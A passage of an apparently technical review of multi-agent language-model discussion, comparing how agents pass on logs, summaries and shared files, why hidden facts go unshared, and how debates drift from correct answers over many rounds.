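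In fact-checking, summaries raised accuracy by 9 to 32 points. The agents also agreed sooner, so they read about as many tokens as with logs, or fewer. In the discharge task, summaries more than doubled the number of tokens read and changed accuracy by −4.5, +2.0 and +1.5 points. The percentages suggest a sample of 199 patients. The standard error of each score would then be about 3.5 points, which is too large to detect differences of this size.

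Speaking order mattered more in the discharge task, where a fixed order beat a random one by about 13 points in both conditions. Perhaps the fixed order made it easier for the agent that had information on the course of the hospital stay to influence the others.

Wang and colleagues also define a token-accuracy ratio to weigh accuracy against cost. It counts written tokens four times because OpenAI charged four times as much for them:

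```
ratio  =  accuracy / (tokens read + 4 · tokens written)
```

For fact-checking in a fixed order with logs, this is 70.4/(13,361 + 4 × 1,155), or 0.0039. The best discussion method in that task scored 0.0213, so the normalised ratio is 0.18. By this measure, logs beat summaries in five of the six comparisons, including two where summaries were more accurate, by 9 and 14 points.

The ratio favours low token use far more than accuracy, because halving the tokens raises it as much as doubling the accuracy. Wang and colleagues didn't calculate it for votes or single agents. On the discharge task, a plain vote without discussion was right only 47.2 percent of the time, but its normalised ratio would be about 1.5, higher than that of the highest-ranked discussion method, which was right 58.8 percent of the time.

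### Why the summaries may have helped

A last-round log can lose a fact that only one agent holds. If the agent with the sentence about the seven seasons quotes it in round 1 but only repeats its verdict in round 2, the sentence is missing from the other agents' input in round 3. A summary of the earlier rounds can preserve the fact.

But the agents with summaries also read the full last round, so they saw more of the discussion than the agents with logs did. Giving agents the full text of every round might have helped just as much, although Wang and colleagues didn't test that. Their results support keeping something from older rounds, but they don't show that a summary is better than the original text.

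Writing the summaries may itself also have helped. In fact-checking, agents in the summary condition wrote four to six times as many tokens per round as those in the log condition. Setting out the evidence before answering gives an agent an extra step of reasoning, whether or not it has forgotten anything.

### Summaries by an instructor

In another set of discussions, an extra agent, the instructor, wrote one summary for all the agents. It also chose who would speak, decided when to stop and gave the final answer. The next table compares these discussions with the most accurate discussions without an instructor and with single agents.

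| Accuracy in percent (tokens read and written) | Fact-checking | Discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Best discussion without an instructor | 86.4 (36,210) | 59.8 (18,103) |
| Instructor, all at once | 86.9 (2,601) | 46.2 (15,531) |
| Instructor, fixed order | 85.4 (3,311) | 58.8 (5,708) |
| Agent with the best single piece of evidence | 88.7 (225) | 60.8 (650) |
| One agent with all the evidence | 90.5 (338) | 57.8 (1,410) |

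Among the discussion methods without an instructor, the one that did best on fact-checking let agents choose whom to address. On the discharge task, the same method took almost ten rounds and over 400,000 tokens per patient but scored only 50.8 percent.

Wang and colleagues recommend summaries by an instructor, which came with the highest ratio in both tasks. But they tested these summaries only together with the instructor's other powers, so the benefit may come from its choice of speakers or its final decision. In three of the four cases, discussions averaged between 1.03 and 1.16 rounds, which means that at most 3 to 16 percent reached a second round. Summaries of earlier rounds can therefore have influenced few of those answers, and most of the savings must come from stopping early. In the fourth case, where discussions lasted about two rounds, accuracy was 46.2 percent, the same as with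 self-written summaries.

No discussion beat the best-informed single agent in either task. In practice, nobody would know in advance which sentence of evidence is relevant, so the fairer comparison is with one agent that reads everything. That agent beat every discussion in fact-checking. In the discharge task, it beat six of the nine discussion methods and tied with a seventh. In both tasks it used a small fraction of the tokens that the discussions used. By the token-accuracy ratio, it would score 8.4 and 4.5 times as high as the best discussion. When all the evidence fits into one prompt and nothing prevents the agents from sharing it, these results favour giving it all to a single agent.

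### Facts that agents never mention

A transmission rule can pass on only what the agents write. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found that groups often fail earlier, in what the agents write. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, contains 65 decisions based on the hidden profile, an experiment from social psychology. The facts that all agents know favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when the agents combine facts that each holds alone. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

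In one task, four agents must evacuate a village to a city across a bridge, a town beyond a tunnel, or a hill. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. Each also has one private fact:

- Agent 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge.
- Agent 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Agent 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
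- Agent 4 knows that a fire has blocked the truck.

None of these facts alone rules out the bridge or the tunnel, but together they rule out both. That leaves the hill, which is still accessible by road.

The agents spoke in turn, one or two sentences at a time, and read the earlier messages. Across 15 models, they chose the right option 30.1 percent of the time after the discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1 percent. On three of the tasks, people in groups of four were right 38.5 percent of the time after a 15-minute chat, and 60.4 percent when they had all the facts from the start.

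To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks:

| Accuracy in percent | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts, then a decision | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Each agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |

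The last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them. Summaries helped Gemini much more than GPT-4.1, but a summariser can't include a fact that no agent has mentioned. In the third row, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This worked much better than summarising for GPT-4.1, and about as well as summarising for Gemini.

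The scores for ordinary discussion are oddly low, given that GPT-4.1 averaged about 34 percent on the complete benchmark and Gemini-2.5-Flash 55 percent. Either these 18 tasks were unusually hard or some setting was different, so the gains might be smaller elsewhere. But the first and last rows are so far apart that their order is hardly in doubt.

Asking agents to share their information helps less than ensuring that they share it. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, telling agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23.3 to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent. Single agents given all the facts from the start scored 73.3 percent.

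Larger groups also did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion improved accuracy by 34.8 points among three agents but by only 0.6 among seven. Groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and the groups of seven had only five tasks, so the exact figures mean little.

### Asking the right agent for evidence

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that steers the discussion without answering the question itself. After every message, each agent reports how probable it finds each option. The controller then makes one of four requests: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or let a quiet agent share its information. The agent that disagrees most with the group responds to the first two requests, and the agent that has spoken least responds to the other two. All agents read the complete transcript, as in an ordinary discussion, so the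 method changes what they write but not what the script passes on.

Across 12 models, from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to DeepSeek-v4-Pro, groups scored about 27 percent on HiddenBench when agents spoke in a fixed order and 83 percent with the best controller, a set of simple rules. Accuracy fell the most when the controller no longer called on quiet agents, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that unspoken facts are the main problem.

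The controlled groups also beat single agents with all the facts, which averaged 70 percent. That 13-point lead is less certain than the gain over ordinary discussion. The controlled groups' scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the others are multiples of 1/195, so the two sets of results probably cover different selections of tasks. The single agents also answered immediately, whereas the controlled groups had several rounds to reason. On a second benchmark, about planning group trips, even discussion in a fixed order beat agents with all the facts, 49.8 to 36.6 percent. So putting all the evidence in one prompt isn't always best, at least when the agent has to answer immediately.

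The controller requires a lot of computation. To check a request, the system tries every available request from the same point in the discussion, with a new message and new probability estimates each time, and keeps only one. Babu and colleagues prove a limit on how often the controller's choice falls far short of the best available request. But they measure the shortfall by the agents' uncertainty, disagreement, repetition and similar signs, so the proof doesn't guarantee a right answer.

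### What deployed teams hand over

Agent teams in commercial software usually split up the work, so each agent ends up with different information. Developers' documents from 2026 mostly describe passing on short reports and shared files instead of full logs. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of a programming tool, describes a lead agent that starts several teammates. Each teammate receives the project's standing instructions and a written assignment, but none of the lead's conversation, so the manual advises including all task-specific details in the assignment. Teammates can message each other and consult a shared task list, and the software sends each teammate's final answer to the lead.

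Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-service agent that needs to know about an order, when the full order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens. A second agent reads the history and returns the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Anthropic recommends this when a subtask produces over 1,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant material and it is clear in advance what to extract. Hidden-profile tasks don't meet the second condition, because no agent knows which of its facts will matter.

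According to the same guide, information degrades with each handover. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing code, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic therefore advises dividing work by the information it needs. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context includes the reasons for its decisions. A separate agent can still run the finished tests, since that requires little background information.

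Runkle, writing for the software company LangChain, describes a similar design in which the main agent keeps the conversation and its helpers retain nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work well together when they treat each other like software tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble as long-term colleagues without a clear hierarchy.

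According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of an essay by Walden Yan of the company Cognition, agents should share the full record of their work rather than short reports. Yan argues that an agent that gets only a summary or a single message doesn't know what other agents have already decided, and so misunderstands its task.

The measurements in these documents cover whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of handing over reports instead of logs. Runkle cites a team of agents that beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on internal research tests. But Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several companies a single agent that loaded instructions as needed frequently produced better results than a team, often faster and at lower cost. The tasks may explain the difference, since agents can search for separate pieces of information independently, whereas a conversation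 with one customer is hard to divide. Anthropic's estimate that teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent also covers all coordination, not just the reports.

### Shared files that agents search

The largest teams use shared storage. In September 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Early attempts failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from a Columbia University laboratory. The agents succeeded after moving to the laboratory's platform, also called Prove2Me, which records how each statement depends on others. Anthropic says the platform also stored a plain-language description of every statement so agents could find and reuse each other's results.

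Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, then had 1,000 agents reproduce the proof without this platform. The agents used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, and kept their proofs in a common repository. They took 28.7 hours instead of 11 days and wrote about two billion tokens, a third as many as before. The comparison doesn't show that the database was better than the platform, because the team was larger, used a newer model and started with 47 proved results from the earlier project.

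No agent could have read two billion tokens of other agents' work in its prompt. With a database, each agent looks up what it needs, and if its first search misses something, it can go back to the original text, which it couldn't do if a summary had replaced the discussion. The agents also had less need to read each other's reasoning than agents in a debate do, because once the computer has checked a proof, another agent can rely on the statement without reading the proof.

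Storing a message doesn't guarantee that an agent reads it in time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user but shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everybody. In the food-order setting, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the orders did.

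## Drift over many rounds

Tillmann notes that many studies of debate report results only up to three or four rounds. In longer debates, agents sometimes abandon a correct solution. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) call this "problem drift" and define it as a systematic decline in performance over the rounds as agents gradually move away from the original task.

### The FOCUS score

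After every round, a program scores the group's current solution between 0 (wrong) and 1 (right). The FOCUS score of a round is the change since the round before:

```
FOCUS(r)  =  score(r) − score(r − 1)
```

Adding up these changes gives the drift of the whole debate, and a negative sum counts as problem drift. Here are two invented debates of four rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Sum |
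|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate A, score | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | |
| Debate A, FOCUS | | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Debate B, score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | |
| Debate B, FOCUS | | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The intermediate scores cancel out, so the sum is always the last score minus the first. Debate A changed direction twice and debate B declined slowly, but both have a drift of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A debate that goes from right to wrong and back to right has a sum of zero. Becker and colleagues therefore also count the debates that drift at any point and measure the share of these that recover, meaning the score returns to or exceeds its earlier level.

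A negative FOCUS score is evidence of a worse answer, but it doesn't show the cause or whether the agents have left the subject. Becker and colleagues also tried a version that uses embeddings to compare the meaning of the agents' messages with that of the task description. It had almost no correlation with the original score (0.024). They rejected it because embeddings capture complex reasoning poorly, and because agents can discuss a side issue and still answer correctly.

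### Drift and three similar failures

Several other problems also lower the score in later rounds, and FOCUS can't distinguish them. In the gem problem, where the right answer is 595, they might look like this:

- *Drift*: all three agents have agreed on 595. One then wonders whether the question is only about rubies and emeralds, and the group changes its answer to 420. The agents had no disagreement to settle, and their prompts were short and complete.
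- *Conformity*: agent 2 gives up 595 because the two others answer 225. To test for this, the script can ask agent 2 to reconsider without showing it the other responses. If it then keeps 595, reading its peers caused the change.
- *Loss of detail*: after several rewritings, the summary no longer contains the subtraction 175 − 35, and the agents go back to assuming 40 rubies. If the error disappears when they read the original responses instead, the summary was at fault.
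- *Context overflow*: the transcript fills the context window and an agent returns an empty answer. Rerunning the debate with a larger window restores the score.

These failures can occur together, since one agent may introduce a mistake that the others adopt because they tend to conform.

One of the debates that Becker and colleagues print is close to the first case. Fernando's meal plan includes three lunches and three dinners a week, but the cafeteria closes at weekends and he eats dinner at home on Fridays. He can choose three of five days for lunch and three of four for dinner, which gives 10 × 4 = 40 combinations. All three agents accepted this answer in round 1. In round 2, one agent looked for a different approach and got stuck repeating the same phrase. Another wrongly decided that Friday had to be a lunch day and proposed a new formula, which gives 24. The group voted for that formula.

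### Ten tasks over seven rounds

The main experiments used three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, each with a different expert role, such as statistician. They debated for seven rounds and voted on a solution after each. The table shows how the score changed between rounds 1 and 7 in 677 to 1,486 debates per task. The last column gives the share of drifting debates that recovered at some point.

| Percent of debates | Improved | Worsened | Recovered, of those that drifted |
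|---|---|---|---|
| ETPC (paraphrasing) | 26.5 | 69.5 | 19.8 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries of news) | 37.9 | 54.1 | 19.0 |
| WMT19 (translation) | 13.2 | 69.9 | 8.5 |
| StrategyQA | 3.7 | 5.8 | 18.5 |
| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | 6.8 | 8.6 | 39.4 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra) | 3.8 | 4.7 | 39.1 |
| GPQA | 8.1 | 8.7 | 23.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4.0 | 8.7 | 25.9 |
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | 5.7 | 8.2 | 45.4 |
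| IFEval (following instructions) | 6.1 | 11.8 | 44.7 |

The high figures for the three writing tasks are less alarming than they look, because any decrease in score counts as drift, however small. A program scored these texts by their similarity to a single reference text. In one translation debate, the agents argued over replacing "statement" with "assertion" or "claim". Such a change can lower the score without making the translation noticeably worse.

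On the other seven tasks, a worse score nearly always means that a right answer became wrong. More debates worsened than improved on every task, but the net loss of accuracy ranged from 0.6 points on GPQA to 5.7 on IFEval. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 4.6 points. Chance could easily account for the differences on GPQA, AQUA-RAT and WinoGrande. On GPQA, 59 debates worsened and 55 improved, which is close to the balance that Choi and colleagues' counting model predicts.

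Becker and colleagues link low recovery rates to subjective or complex tasks. The evidence for the link to complexity is mixed, because debates on AQUA-RAT, which they class as complex, recovered about as often as those on WinoGrande.

Results were far worse in a further test with the newer gpt-5-mini on MMLU-Pro, where 58.9 percent of debates deteriorated and 29.9 percent improved. But none of these 355 debates had the right answer throughout, compared with about half of the Llama debates, so a fault in extracting or scoring the answers seems more likely than drift on this scale.

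### Drift without a long history

With voting, agents could read only the previous round's messages, the last voted solution and anything others had already written in the current round. Each response was limited to 1,024 tokens, so an agent never had to read more than about 5,000 tokens of discussion. These debates therefore drifted even though no agent read a long transcript or came close to overflowing its context.

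The short memory may have contributed to the drift. Once the group votes for a wrong solution, the earlier right one disappears from the prompts within two rounds unless an agent repeats it. The agents then have to solve the problem again to recover. Becker and colleagues didn't test a longer memory, so the effect of keeping the complete history remains unclear.

The instructions probably encouraged drift too. Every prompt told the agents to improve the current solution, although they could also say they agreed with it. In 99 percent of cases, the agents first agreed within two rounds, but the debate continued to round 7. Many debate systems stop at the first agreement and would avoid most of these extra rounds.

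On MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the total loss in accuracy had occurred by the end of round 2. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points in that round, then by another 0.3 to 1.0 points in each later round.

### What experts found in drifting debates

Eight researchers in language processing labeled 170 excerpts, each containing the round in which the solution got worse and the round before it. They could give an excerpt more than one label.

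| Problem | Examples | Excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | repetition, circular discussion | 60 |
| Low-quality feedback | excessive criticism or agreement | 45 |
| Lack of clarity | overanalysis, insignificant changes | 43 |
| Task non-compliance | going off topic, ignoring instructions | 35 |
| Knowledge gap | invented facts, unsupported assumptions | 28 |
| Logical error | faulty reasoning | 28 |
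| Low-quality engagement | minimal or disjointed contributions | 25 |
| Linguistic error | ungrammatical or endlessly repeated text | 23 |
| None of these | | 29 |
| Other | | 8 |

Becker and colleagues point out that a lack of progress can't lower the score by itself, because the score falls only if the answer changes. They attribute the drop to agents that have nothing new to say and start making small, unnecessary changes. This fits the debate about Fernando's meals. But the experts labelled only debates that drifted, so we don't know whether repetition is any rarer in debates that stay on course. Each excerpt also had only one annotator, so we can't check how consistently the experts used the labels.

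### Detecting drift and correcting it

During a real debate, nobody knows the right answer, so the script can't calculate FOCUS. Becker and colleagues instead had the agents' own model compare the solutions from two successive rounds and judge whether the newer solution was worse. On MMLU-Pro, this detector caught 57 percent of the declines and raised a false alarm in 8 percent of the other rounds.

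Because declines are rare, most of the alarms were false. At these rates, 1,000 rounds with 24 declines would produce about 14 correct alarms and 78 false ones, which matches the reported precision of 15 percent. The detector was 91 percent accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 98 percent accurate.

After an alarm, either a fourth agent gave the others feedback based on the list of problems above, or the agents repeated the round once. To test these remedies separately from the detector, Becker and colleagues first used the correct answers to decide when to intervene. Averaged over three runs, the number of drifting debates out of 373 fell from 49.0 to 39.7 with feedback and to 35.7 with repetition. These are reductions of 19 and 27 percent, but the paper reports 31 percent for feedback. The test favours both remedies because agents get another attempt only after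 their answer has become worse.

The next table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro in rounds 1 and 7 when the detector decided. Under "consensus", agents edit a shared draft directly instead of voting.

| Accuracy in percent, round 1 → round 7 | No remedy | Feedback | Repeated round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, voting | 60.3 → 55.7 | 63.3 → 60.1 | 59.0 → 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, consensus | 59.7 → 57.5 | 60.8 → 56.7 | 61.2 → 57.8 |
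| Qwen2-7B, voting | 42.9 → 39.2 | 40.2 → 39.4 | 42.3 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, consensus | 43.6 → 41.2 | 41.9 → 39.5 | 39.7 → 35.7 |

Accuracy fell after round 1 in all twelve cases, so stopping there would have been better than using either remedy. The apparent benefit of feedback was greatest for Llama with voting, where final accuracy was 4.5 points higher than without feedback, but 3 of those points were already present in round 1, before the detector had two solutions to compare. With consensus, Llama lost more accuracy with either remedy than with neither.

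According to the paper, feedback reduced Qwen's accuracy loss with voting from 3.66 points to 0.08, but the accuracies it reports, 40.21 and 39.41 percent, differ by 0.80 points. The loss was smaller with feedback because Qwen started at a lower accuracy. It finished at almost the same accuracy with feedback as without.

### What each transmission rule should do to drift

If agents drift because they keep reworking a solution they have already accepted, the transmission rules should have different effects:

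- Sending only the last round in full removes old mistakes from the prompt, but also old solutions that were right.
- Sending the whole history keeps the right solution available. It also preserves every mistake, and the transcript may eventually overflow.
- A confidence filter helps if it recognises a new mistake, which is less likely when the agents' own model does the rating.
- A filter for disagreement could increase drift after the agents have agreed, because it is likely to pass on a new error and drop one of the right responses.
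- Removing repeated answers, as Zeng and colleagues do, ends the exchange once everyone agrees. This prevents later drift, but also later corrections.
- A summary can keep an early solution in view for many rounds, provided that it survives each rewriting.

### Accuracy over the rounds under different rules

Becker and colleagues measured drift without comparing transmission rules. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* and *Hear Both Sides* compare rules over several rounds but don't calculate FOCUS. Their results are still informative about drift, because the average FOCUS score of a set of right-or-wrong questions is the change in accuracy from one round to the next. This average doesn't show how many debates worsened and how many improved.

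In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, three agents debated for 2 to 10 rounds with full transmission, self-rating or the perplexity filter. Accuracy generally rose with the number of rounds for Qwen2.5-7B under all three rules. For DeepSeek-Math-7B it sometimes fell, and neither filter reliably prevented this, so whether longer debates helped seems to have depended more on the model than on the rule. Self-rating usually worked better than perplexity for Qwen2.5-7B and worse for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

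*Hear Both Sides* followed two small Qwen models over longer debates on arithmetic and formal logic. Most methods improved in the first rounds and then levelled off or declined slightly. Diversity-aware retention, which filters for disagreement, stayed ahead of the others throughout. The table uses the paper's results for four agents to show the change between the first and second exchanges, averaged over six benchmarks.

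| Change in accuracy, in points | Everything sent | Perplexity filter | Diversity-aware retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.5 | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| Falcon3-7B | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.8 | +2.6 | −0.8 |

No rule consistently prevents a decline. Diversity-aware retention leads because it does better in the first exchange, not because it loses less in the second. With Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, for example, its accuracy fell from 77.6 to 70.4 percent, while that of full transmission fell from 60.0 to 50.2. The perplexity filter's gain with Llama-3.1-8B is partly a recovery from a very poor first exchange. These figures cover only the step from the first exchange to the second, so they can't show whether the rules diverge later.

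Much longer debates don't always reduce accuracy either. In 14-round debates run by Wang, Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost accuracy on GPQA after round 3, but GPT-4.1 gained accuracy on GSM8K.

### Repeated rewriting and recursive summaries

The comparisons over several rounds do not cover summaries, including recursive ones, where each summary builds on the last. Two studies of repeated rewriting show how quickly losses can accumulate, though neither involves debate or recursive summaries.

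Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai with Llama-3.1-8B, the story had become that a bus was fined $50,000 because of a falling rock, and after 100, that a small car received $50,000 in compensation.

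In a harder version, two models shared the work and each trip passed through both French and Thai. Only 6 percent of the facts in the text still agreed with the original after ten trips, and 4 percent after 100, so nearly all the damage came in the first ten. Texts also lost facts steadily over 100 repetitions when models only had to rephrase English news articles without changing the meaning.

A stricter prompt, which forbade adding, omitting or changing any detail, reduced the drift. So did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature near zero, the text lost a little accuracy in the first two translations into French and back, then remained stable. At 1.0, the setting Becker and colleagues used for their debates, it kept losing accuracy.

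These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, but much stronger ones also lose content. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields. The models had to make a complicated edit and then reverse it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and then merging them. Each step was a new session that began with the latest version of the document. The table shows how similar the result was to the original.

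| Similarity in percent | After 2 edits | After 4 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 93.5 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 90.1 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 79.8 | 62.2 | 49.5 |

The losses accumulate more slowly than they would at a constant rate. If Gemini kept 96.8 percent of the remaining content in every pair of edits, 72 percent would be left after ten pairs, but Laban and colleagues measured 80.9 percent. The earlier calculation for summaries, in which each rewriting keeps a step with probability 0.9, may therefore overestimate the losses in long debates.

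The first summary in a five-round debate is rewritten at most four times, so the early columns are the most relevant, though they aren't direct estimates for summaries. The edits were more complicated than summarising a few solutions to a word problem, but they were meant to preserve everything, whereas a summary leaves things out on purpose.

Agents in an ordinary debate still have the original question, unlike the models in these rewriting chains, and can recover from a bad summary. But a recursive summary is much closer to a rewriting chain when it carries a fact that only one agent holds. Writing each summary from the original responses would avoid repeated rewriting, but the summariser would have to read the whole history every time.
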